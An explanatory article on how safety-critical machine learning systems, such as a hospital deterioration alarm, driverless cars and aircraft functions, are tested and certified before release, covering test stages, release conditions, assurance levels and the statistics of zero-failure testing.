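# Testing safety-critical machine learning systems before release

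## The environments a system passes through before release

A safety-critical system, such as an airliner's flight controls or the software that steers a driverless car, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Some of these systems now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Testing before release means finding out how such a system fails while its failures still do little harm, and using that evidence to decide whether to let it act on real people, traffic or machines. Teams test in stages, each in a setting more like the real one than the last.

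One example of a safety-critical system is a hospital alarm that estimates patients' risk of deteriorating. Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate during their stay, and they tend to do better when staff notice early. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such alarm, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for adults on ordinary wards. Each time a new observation arrives, the alarm computes a score from 0 to 100 using 97 inputs from the patient's electronic record, including heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and nurses' observations. A high score means the patient is more likely to die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The team set the threshold for moderate risk at 93 and for high risk at 97. An algorithm derived the scoring rule from the records of about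 900,000 earlier admissions. The alarm can fail by not going off when a patient declines, or by going off so often that staff stop responding.

### Four environments

In software, an environment is a set of computers, data and connections in which a copy of a system can run. Programmers write and try out code in the development environment. For a learned system, they also train candidate models there and choose among them. A test environment is any setting built so that the system can fail without real consequences. The staging environment is the last test environment before release. The team makes it match the production environment as closely as it can, which is the live setting where the system's outputs affect real people, data or machines.

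*Working in pre-production environments* (2016), the British government's guidance for teams that build its digital services, describes the same arrangement, with an integration environment in the middle where code from several developers comes together. It requires teams to test thoroughly in staging, a replica of production, before they put anything live. For a website, a lapse here usually means a broken page, which the team fixes by restoring the old version. If a system misses a cardiac arrest, restoring the old version can't undo the harm to the patient.

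In the hospital case, Churpek and colleagues first computed scores on laboratory servers from a fixed set of old records. The live system ran on rented cloud computers and received its data through the message feed that hospitals use to pass records between programs. A staging environment for such an alarm would copy the feed and the cloud machines without connecting them to a ward. The team would also have to isolate it so that a test patient's alert could never page a real nurse.

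The value of a test result depends on environment fidelity, which is how closely the system's behaviour in the test environment matches its behaviour in production. Differences often have mundane causes. If engineers update a model more often than the server that runs it, the model may call on software that the server lacks, so Google's engineering course *Production ML systems* advises running each new model in a sealed-off copy of the server first. For the alarm, differences can arise because hospital staff correct values after filing them and enter vital signs late under an earlier time, so a stored record can be tidier than the data available to the live system.

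### The ladder of stages

Each stage brings the system nearer to real conditions, and a failure there costs more than it would have cost one stage earlier. The usual order is this:

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The finished model runs on a test set: data that nobody used to train it or to choose between versions | How often the model errs on cases like those already on record | Trouble with late or missing inputs; what people do with the output |
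| Simulator | Software imitates the surroundings and reacts to what the system does | Responses to rare or dangerous events that nobody could safely stage | Faults that depend on something the simulator's builders left out or got wrong |
| Test rig | The system runs on its target platform (the hardware and software it will have after release) with artificial inputs, or on a closed track | Faults of timing, memory, sensors and wiring | The variety of live conditions |
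| Silent trial | The system runs on live inputs while nobody sees or acts on its outputs | Missing data, delays, and how many alerts it would raise in a day | Any effect of its outputs on people or surroundings |
| Supervised live use | The outputs count, in a few places, with a person ready to step in | How people use the system, ignore it or trust it too much | Most rare failures; how the system fares once the supervisor has gone |
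| Wider release | More sites and users, with less supervision | Rare failures and unfamiliar conditions | Anything in time to protect the first people whom a fault harms |

Fields differ in the environments they use for testing. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, Bista (2026) starts with held-out scenarios and simulator stress tests, followed by replay in a "digital twin" (a software double of one particular installation), a silent trial, and a limited live release. Bista allows full release only after the team has tested its monitoring and its means of going back to the old version. Medicine tends not to use a simulator. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, lists six stages. The first two use old records, first from the developers' own patients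 and then from other places and periods. The next three are a silent trial, a small study with clinicians, and a randomized trial, and the last is surveillance after release. Medicine probably skips the simulator because hospitals have millions of records of real patients, while a believable artificial patient is hard to build. Carmakers are in roughly the opposite position, since they can build an artificial street but cannot wait for enough real cases of rare events, such as a child running into the road.

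Test stages that look similar can catch different faults, so dropping one can let a fault through. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the software of embodied agents (programs that control a body such as a robot) in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and then in a silent stage. Instability in how the system retried failed actions appeared only under the live timing of the silent stage. A weakened ability to recover from errors showed up fully in the sandbox, and the silent stage revealed nothing more about it.

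The largest gap between successive test environments is between the silent trial and supervised use. In a silent trial, the system runs on production inputs but nobody acts on its outputs, so its mistakes affect no one and the trial provides no evidence that the system helps. Medical papers can easily obscure this difference because they call a study "prospective" whenever it follows patients as they arrive. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of the clinical literature, warns against treating that label as evidence of benefit when the system ran alongside care without influencing it.

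### Verification and validation

Engineers use the evidence from these stages for verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it is fit for its intended use. For verification, NASA requires separate proof, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements document. For validation, it checks the product against what customers and users expect in the setting where they will use it.

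For the alarm, a requirement might read, "The system shall compute a new score whenever a new observation arrives." A tester can verify that in an afternoon. Whether a ward with the alarm loses fewer patients is a question for validation, and checking against the specification can't answer it. Churpek and colleagues acknowledge that a score can separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones very well without changing outcomes, because staff must respond to it with an action that saves the patient, and the bad outcome must be preventable.

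The specification may also be slightly wrong, a fault that only validation catches. Churpek and colleagues counted any move from the ward to intensive care as deterioration, and could not separate planned transfers from unexpected ones. A model could therefore meet a detection target partly by predicting transfers that doctors had already planned.

The word "validation" means different things in different fields. In *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a memorandum from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to firms seeking approval for aircraft and their parts, validation means determining that the requirements are correct and complete. An aircraft team can therefore do much of its validation on paper, before anything is built. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to compare candidate models, which is a step in development and not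 evidence that a model is fit for use. Doctors use "external validation" to mean running a fixed model on patients from other hospitals or other years. A supplier who reports that a model "has passed validation" could mean any of these, so a buyer has to ask which.

### Why learned systems strain ordinary testing

Conventional testing relies on tracing code back to requirements. Someone writes a requirement for the whole system, engineers split it into smaller requirements, programmers write code to meet each one, and testers check the code against them. When a test fails, engineers can trace the failure to lines of code that a programmer can correct. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) includes this traceability in what a manufacturer has to show for medical device software.

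A learned component's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code. The eCARTv5 patient alarm uses a general method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Trained on other data, the same code would have produced a different alarm. An inspector could approve every line of the code and still not know whether the alarm overlooks patients with heart failure. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also reports that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by splitting requirements into smaller ones, and that its performance depends heavily on the data used in training and in operation.

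Testers of learned components also have no list of items to check. *SoK* (2026), a study of how laboratories evaluate security products, contrasts a learned component with a conventional encryption product. The claim for an encryption product is a list of methods, versions and key sizes, which a tester checks one at a time. A learned component computes a function over a vast range of inputs, and nobody could have specified its typical failures before people discovered them. *SoK* treats the question of what a requirement for such a component should assert as an open problem.

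If each of the alarm's 97 inputs could take only two values, normal or abnormal, there would be 2⁹⁷ combinations, roughly 1.6 × 10²⁹, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about five trillion years to try them all. Most conventional software is also too complex to test exhaustively, as the FDA pointed out in 2002, but a tester can infer more from each test of it. A programmer who has written "if the pulse is above 130, raise the alert" can test 129, 130 and 131 and be fairly confident about 150. The alarm's decision trees also have thresholds, but the training algorithm placed them, in huge numbers, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. A correct score for one patient is therefore weak evidence about a patient who differs slightly.

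For most inputs, nobody knows the right answer. Testers call this the oracle problem, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on how the software development life cycle has to change for AI, lists it among the main reasons traditional testing falls short. For example, nobody knows the correct score for a 70-year-old with a slightly fast pulse at three in the morning. The record shows what happened over the next 24 hours, but if a doctor stepped in and the patient recovered, it looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Metamorphic testing gets around part of the problem. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Entering a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit, with the unit correctly marked, should leave the score unchanged. This method catches inconsistency, but a model that is consistently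 wrong will still pass.

Writing tests before code is difficult in machine learning. According to Google's course for engineers, nobody can write a test for a model's error before training it, because the achievable error only becomes clear during development. This is a nuisance for a film recommender but more serious for a safety-critical system, because a pass mark based on the error the model achieved has no connection to what patients or passengers need.

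### What aviation and medical regulation contribute

Medical device and aviation regulators required evidence before use long before learned systems existed, and both scale the requirement to the potential harm. FDA reasoned that "a developer cannot test forever", so a manufacturer must reach a level of confidence that suits the hazard. Low-risk devices may need only baseline checks, while riskier ones need more. Aviation uses formal assurance levels, which set how much evidence a part requires according to how severe its failure would be. Road vehicle regulation is moving the same way. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must supply evidence from simulation, track testing and real-world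 trials, according to UN News (2026), and must show that their test environments are credible.

A system can be cleared for use without evidence of benefit. The FDA cleared the eCARTv5 alarm based on its scores for old and live records. Churpek and colleagues state that a study of the alarm in actual use is still needed to learn how it affects care.

The older methods do not fully transfer to machine learning. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA accepted that its requirements-based approach does not suit the trained parts of a system, and proposed "learning assurance" for them. This shifts scrutiny to the training process, the checks on it, and the data, which must be correct, complete and representative of operations. EASA also acknowledged that some of the methods applicants would need for the most critical functions were not yet available, and said it would not initially accept learned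 components in those functions. A draft successor (EASA, 2026), open for comment until 12 August 2026, extends the guidance to systems that operate with no person present.

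## Setting the conditions for release before testing starts

A release condition is a measurable requirement that a system must meet before it moves to the next stage. The team has to set it before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, developers who already know how a learned hospital alarm performed, for example, can choose the alert threshold, patient group or measure that makes it look best, and call that the requirement. EASA similarly says in its March 2024 concept paper that applicants should decide how they will judge whether their data are representative before they run the checks, so that they don't end up justifying whatever they find.

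To set failure limits that don't depend on the model, the team starts with how the system will be used. It states the system's purpose and where it will operate, lists what could go wrong, grades how bad each failure would be, and works out how often each one could happen before the risk became unacceptable.

### Intended use and operating domain

A statement of intended use names the users, the task and the decision the output may influence. EASA, in its paper for civil aviation authorities, suggests also asking what the system should not be used for. For the deterioration alarm, the statement might read: "The alarm prompts nurses to reassess adult ward patients who may deteriorate within 24 hours. Staff must not treat a low score as a reason to discharge a patient." The second sentence limits what the team has to test. If doctors discharged patients because of low scores, the team would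 need to know how often a low score is wrong among patients nearly ready to go home, which a test of the alerts would not show.

The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers define it one parameter at a time. EASA asks for two versions, one for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component, and uses the common term "operational design domain" only for the component's version. Its objective DA-03 requires applicants to trace the component's version back to the system's. One of EASA's worked examples is a camera system from the company Daedalean that helps pilots of light aircraft line up with a runway. The whole system works on hard runways, in daylight and clear weather, and its parameters include altitude, distance to the runway, sideways deviation and time of day. The neural network receives only images of 512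 by 512 pixels, so its domain also needs ranges for brightness and contrast.

The permitted range of one parameter can depend on another, as altitude does on distance during a landing. The component's range can also be narrower than the system's, in which case something else has to cover the difference. For the alarm, a hospital and its supplier might agree on these ranges:

| Parameter | Whole system | Learned component | What happens outside the component's range |
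|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 18 and over | 18 and over | No score, and the screen shows why |
| Place | Ordinary adult wards | Ordinary adult wards | Scoring stops when the patient moves to intensive care |
| Age of the latest vital signs | Up to 12 hours | Up to 6 hours | The system asks a nurse for new readings |
| Laboratory results | With or without | At least one set in the past 48 hours | A simple points score based on vital signs takes over |

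The system must also detect when an input falls outside these ranges. That is fairly easy for a table of numbers, but EASA warns that it is much harder for images.

EASA lets developers refine the learned component's domain during development until the component meets its performance requirements. A supplier could abuse this freedom by excluding each group of patients on whom the alarm does badly until it passes on the rest. One safeguard is to fix the whole system's domain first and add a release condition on coverage. For example, the condition could require the learned component to produce a score on at least 95% of the days that adults spend on the wards.

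### Hazards and their severity

A hazard analysis covers what would happen if each function failed to act, acted wrongly, acted late or acted unnecessarily. The alarm could stay silent while a patient declines, raise an alert for a stable patient, or attach a score to the wrong patient. It could also do harm while working as designed, if nurses check patients less often because they rely on it.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, separates a hazard from the hazardous situation and the harm that may follow. If an alarm fails to sound, the hazardous situation is a declining patient whose condition nobody has noticed, and the harm is death or lasting injury. Separating these steps shows where a person might still catch the failure, which affects how good the learned component has to be. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standard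 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Manufacturers write their own criteria into a plan, so a buyer should ask to see those criteria.

How severe a model's failure is depends on how the model is used. EASA's landing camera only displays guidance to a pilot, and its failure could contribute to conditions up to "hazardous", the second-worst grade in aviation. If an engineer connected the same network to an autopilot, EASA would expect the analysis to consider worse conditions.

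### Assurance levels in aviation and medicine

Aviation turns severity into two requirements, a target failure rate and an assurance level. ARP4754, the industry's guidance on developing aircraft systems, covers how to assign the level, and DO-178C, its counterpart for software, lists what programmers must then show. For large aeroplanes the grades are roughly these:

| Severity | Effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Level | Objectives in DO-178C |
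|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to fly reliably | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
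| No safety effect | None | No target | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each possible catastrophic failure separately. Regulators estimated from past accidents that serious ones happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore set a ceiling of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number the official guidance calls arbitrary, and divided the ceiling equally among them. For the smallest light aircraft, American guidance has accepted a rate a thousand times higher.

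According to EASA, safety engineers normally treat only hardware as failing at random and do not quantify the reliability of software. They include the hardware and the input signals in the failure calculation, and rely on the development process to keep programming errors rare enough. A level A program therefore has no measured failure rate of one in a billion, a figure that would be extremely hard to demonstrate by testing.

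IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, similarly has three safety classes, but class A is the least severe, the reverse of aviation's order. A failure could cause no injury in class A, a non-serious injury in class B, and death or serious injury in class C. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail when they assign the class, though safeguards outside the software can lower it. The deterioration alarm would probably be in class C, unless the hospital's other checks made a missed alert harmless.

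Neither scheme sets how accurate a learned component must be. An alarm can miss patients because of how it was trained, even if its code is flawless. EASA therefore departs from its usual practice for learned components. When a system needs a numerical safety assessment, the component gets an error rate as well as an assurance level. The model's measured performance must give a cautious estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur.

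### From a missed patient to a required sensitivity

EASA's concept paper outlines how to derive that rate. Engineers list the ways the component can fail and choose a measure for each. They convert each measure into a probability of failure, add a margin, and allow for any later processing that catches errors. EASA also holds that a learned system should carry no more risk than the conventional one it replaces, so the calculation needs the conventional system's risk as a baseline.

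Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 adults a year on its wards and 500 of them deteriorate. Without an alarm, nurses notice 20% of these patients too late, and one in ten of those dies because of the delay. That makes ten deaths a year. Now suppose that nurses with an alarm check patients less closely, so that they notice 40% of deteriorating patients too late unless they act on an alert. Let s be the alarm's sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients for whom it raises an alert in time, and r the share of those alerts that staff act on. Then:

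deaths per year = 500 × (1 − s × r) × 0.4 × 0.1 = 20 × (1 − s × r)

If s × r is 0.5, ten patients still die each year, so the alarm has not reduced deaths. Halving the deaths to five requires s × r to reach 0.75. If staff act on 90% of correct alerts, the sensitivity has to be at least 0.75 / 0.9, or 84% after rounding up.

Staff will act on 90% of correct alerts only if they don't receive too many false ones. Suppose the nurses can properly follow up eight alerts a day, or 2,920 a year. At 84% sensitivity, 420 of those, or about one in seven, would be correct, which leaves room for 2,500 false alerts. With an average stay of five days, the wards have 50,000 patient-days a year, so the limit is five false alerts per 100 patient-days.

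The unit of this limit matters because a low error rate per score can still produce too many false alerts. A supplier might report that only 1% of scores for stable patients wrongly cross the threshold. If the alarm computes 20 scores per patient per day, it produces about a million scores a year. If each crossing raises an alert, that 1% amounts to about 10,000 false alerts, four times the limit.

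The alarm must meet both conditions at the same alert threshold, and it fails if no threshold satisfies both. Lowering the threshold catches more patients but also raises more false alerts, so a supplier who reports each figure at whichever threshold makes it look best has met neither condition.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption about nurses. It treats the alarm and the nurse as independent safeguards, but both have difficulty catching a patient whose breathing rate nobody recorded. EASA tells engineers who rely on duplicate parts to check that the parts' errors are uncorrelated, and the hospital should check the same for the alarm and the nurses. If nurses are late in noticing 60% of the patients without an alert, instead of 40%, the required sensitivity rises from 84% to 93%. The hospital should therefore measure how often nurses are late in noticing these patients, perhaps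 in a small study of patients whom the alarm would have missed, before it relies on the 84% requirement.

Averages can also hide poor performance for a particular group. EASA has applicants look for regions of the operating domain where errors are concentrated. Under the first set of assumptions, a group of patients is worse off than before if sensitivity for that group falls below 56%, so the team can set 56% as the minimum for every group it has listed in advance. The team also needs a margin, because models usually do somewhat worse on new data than in development. If it expects to lose up to three percentage points, the requirement on the test set becomes 87%. The team should also calculate, before testing, how many patients it needs to show 87% convincingly.

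None of these figures depends on what eCARTv5 or any other model achieved. The team records them with a date, along with what will happen if the alarm fails and who may change the figures. Those people may revise them because conditions on the ward have changed, for example if the hospital hires more nurses and can handle 12 alerts a day, but not because of the test result.

### The W-shaped process

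Engineers draw the conventional process as a V, with requirements going down one side and the tests against them coming back up the other. EASA's learning assurance process turns the V into a W by adding a descent and an ascent for the data and the model:

1. The team writes requirements for the learned component, including its operating domain and the quality of its data.
2. It collects, labels and prepares the data and divides them into separate sets.
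3. It chooses the type of model and the training method, and records the performance it expects on each data set.
4. It trains candidate models and compares them.
5. It measures the chosen model on the test set. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. It converts the model into a form that will run on the target platform.
7. It tests the converted model and checks that the conversion has not changed its behaviour for the worse.
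8. It confirms that the earlier checks were complete and covered the whole operating domain, then verifies the original requirements on the finished system.

If the result at step 5 is poor, the team may have to return to the data, and EASA notes that the team may then need a new test set.

For the first step, Objective DA-02 calls for at least safety, security, functional, operational and interface requirements, plus any others the component needs, such as the ability to handle more users. For the alarm, the safety requirements would include the sensitivity and false-alert limits. An operational requirement would be that the system detect and record inputs outside its domain. An interface requirement might set how quickly a new laboratory result must reach the model.

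Some requirements emerge only during training. Developers might discover that the model works well only with a recent potassium result, which the hospital's laboratory would then have to provide. EASA wants every such requirement sent back to the people who did the safety assessment, who can judge what happens when the laboratory is slow.

The two studies behind EASA's landing-camera example did not explicitly write out the complete requirements that DA-02 calls for, although EASA says that doing so would be central to a real assessment. The example is therefore useful mainly as a guide to handling the data and the model once the requirements are settled.

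### Functions that nobody can fully specify

This gap raises an objection to the whole scheme. An assurance level fixes how thoroughly a developer must show that software meets its requirements, but a learned function gets its behaviour from data and may have no requirements in the usual sense. One standard measure of thoroughness is structural coverage, the share of a program that the tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that this measure is uninformative for a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can score 100%. Moving such a function from level D to level A would then require more documentation that reveals little about the function.

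The objection is right about the evidence, but severity can still be graded. A missed cardiac arrest is equally serious whether the fault lies in a programmer's rule or in a trained model. For a trained model, however, the developer can't turn that grade into a list of tasks.

One reply is to write requirements about data and measured behaviour. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained model:

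- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The applicant then has to show that the deployed system meets each requirement. For the alarm, one such requirement is the sensitivity of 84%. Nobody has to specify the correct score for each patient.

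A weakness of this reply is that the data become part of the specification, so a mistake in the data becomes a mistake in the requirement. For example, eCARTv5's labels count planned moves to intensive care as deterioration, so a model that partly predicts doctors' plans could do well on all six measurements. Somebody has to review what the labels mean, and EASA's process requires this kind of work. The FAA worries that the industry's draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The labelling problem suggests that an applicant needs both process checks and evaluation of the finished model.

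The FAA has already agreed on a way to approve one learned function. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company deliberately chose a level D function, and the pilot makes the decision. The requirement was easy to write because the existing algorithm could presumably supply a correct answer for any input. The case is therefore weak evidence about functions such as recognising a runway or a deteriorating patient, for which no such algorithm exists.

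EASA acknowledges that connecting a model's error statistics to a safety analysis is still difficult. It initially bars learned components from the most critical functions, levels A and B, and it limits those trained without labelled examples to level D. It also does not let developers lower a learned component's level by adding other safeguards around it, as they sometimes can with conventional components.

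### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA's concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are still to come. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

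The draft successor to the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 of 3 June 2026, goes further than the proposed rules. EASA has added systems that operate with no person present, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and logic).

The industry standard that would give manufacturers a shared method is also late. EUROCAE and SAE, the European and American bodies that write aviation standards, are drafting it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting information and use cases.

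Until then, manufacturers agree with each regulator on the evidence, project by project. The FAA does this through "issue papers", such as the one for the cruising-altitude function, and EASA does it through special conditions and similar documents based on its concept papers. The first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, because its drafters, who include regulators, have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

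## How much testing a safety claim needs

A team can use ordinary hospital records to test whether the hospital alarm meets its 87% sensitivity requirement. If the model's true sensitivity is 90%, the team needs about 720 patients who deteriorated to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity is above 87%. If one patient in 20 deteriorates, the team needs records from about 14,400 admissions, which the hospital in the example handles in a year and a half.

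The rarer a failure is, the longer a test has to run before a clean record is good evidence that the system is safe. An alarm that misses one case in ten soon produces enough failures to count, but a driverless car that kills someone once in 100 million miles could be driven for millions of miles without a fatal crash.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a system fails in one trial, which might be a drive, a patient or an hour of flight. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record unlikely. The upper limit on p is the value at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

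(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 drives without a collision show that the collision rate is probably below 1% per drive. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, n trials in a row would pass without a failure less than one time in 20.

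If the system fails once, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If one failure occurs in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, compared with about 3/n if none occur. The team therefore needs 58% more trials to support the same claim than it would with no failures. Two failures raise the limit to about 6.3/n, and three raise it to about 7.8/n.

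The team also has to decide in advance when to stop testing. Suppose it plans for zero failures, sees one, and extends the test until 4.7/n falls below the target. A system whose true failure rate equals the target now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension increases that chance.

The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use, the system stays the same throughout, and testers notice every failure. Driving around the same block 300 times at noon gives little evidence about driving in rain at night. If engineers change the software after a failure, the earlier trials were of a different system. Strictly, the count then restarts at zero unless the engineers can show that the change didn't affect the earlier results.

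### Driving deaths

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for stronger claims, and the time that 100 cars would need if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour:

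| Claim about the death rate, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is really 5% lower | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

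The last two rows give the fleet an 80% chance of passing. A good fleet is much more likely to fail the zero-death test. Cars as safe as human drivers would kill three people, on average, in 275 million miles, and would pass only one time in 20. Even a fleet with an 80% lower death rate would pass only 55% of the time.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, criticises RAND's estimates and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without that distribution. It hardly affects the estimate of 11 billion miles, because a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance.

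The choice between Kalra and Paddock's formula and an exact calculation matters a great deal for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. If the fleet's death rate is 80% lower, the formula gives a required test distance of 177 million miles. That is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths has to drive 275 million miles. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with no more than two deaths.

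Claims about less serious outcomes are much easier to test. Police record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that far in two months.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's targets are stricter still. Applying the zero-failure bound to the failure rates that regulators accept for large aeroplanes gives these test lengths:

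| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per hour | Hours without failure | Time for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A developer with 100 test rigs could complete the testing in the "major" row in about four months. The last row would take more than three centuries even with 1,000 rigs, so no developer could complete it.

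In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a software system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure. They then examined two ways of establishing the failure rate with less testing.

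The first was to extrapolate from the bugs engineers had already fixed. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. They assumed the improvement would continue at the same pace. The program would then need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

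The second was redundancy, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could test each version to one failure in a million and calculate the failure rate of the combined system.

The weakness in relying on several versions of a program is the assumption that they fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could confirm independence for very reliable programs. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both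 would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still probably not produce a joint failure.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 with a different argument. They asked how much someone with almost no prior opinion about a program should trust it after t hours without failure. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the program survives another s hours is t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It would have to run for about a billion hours without failure before the chance of failure in the next hour fell to one in a billion. Anyone who believes the rate is that low after a test of ordinary length must already have believed it for other reasons.

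These arguments concern what a test can show. A program may well be that reliable even if no one can measure it, and less demanding rates may still be measurable. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels that science can justify "relatively modest". Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that measurement is feasible in at least one useful case. Because it isn't feasible in every case, Ashmore expects that standards won't require it, and that developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For a "major" failure, then, a developer with enough test rigs has good reason to run the test even if the regulator doesn't ask for it.

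### Evidence from before the test

The strongest reply to Littlewood and Strigini is to accept their reasoning and add evidence from before the final test. A team usually has some by then, from analysing the system's design, testing its parts, or running an earlier version. Using Bayesian statistics, the team can express that evidence as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results.

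In one simple version, the prior counts as m miles already driven without a failure. After n more failure-free miles, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 / (m + n) instead of 3 / n. If earlier evidence about a driverless car counts as 200 million miles, the car needs 75 million failure-free miles on the road to reach the 275 million.

It is hard to justify counting the earlier evidence as 200 million miles. If it should count as only 20 million, the same road test leaves an upper limit on the death rate nearly three times the human rate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defends RAND's conclusion, provided that miles driven are the only evidence of safety. Anyone who claims safety after fewer miles therefore has to say what the other evidence is and how much it should count.

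A prior also helps show why a short test can reveal a terrible system but provides very little evidence about one that is slightly worse than human drivers. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a car has a flaw that would make it kill people at ten times the human rate, and that without the flaw it would kill nobody. Ten million miles without a death would cut that 10% to under 4%, and 50 million would cut it to about 0.05%. If the suspected flaw would make the car kill at only twice the human rate, 10 million miles without a death would cut the 10% only to 8%.

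Redundancy can also add evidence, if the team measures how often the parts fail together. Suppose a car has two ways of detecting pedestrians, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If just 1% of one detector's failures coincide with the other's, both fail once in a million hours, which is 100 times as often. Two networks trained on the same images may well share more than 1% of their mistakes.

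### Running tests faster than real time

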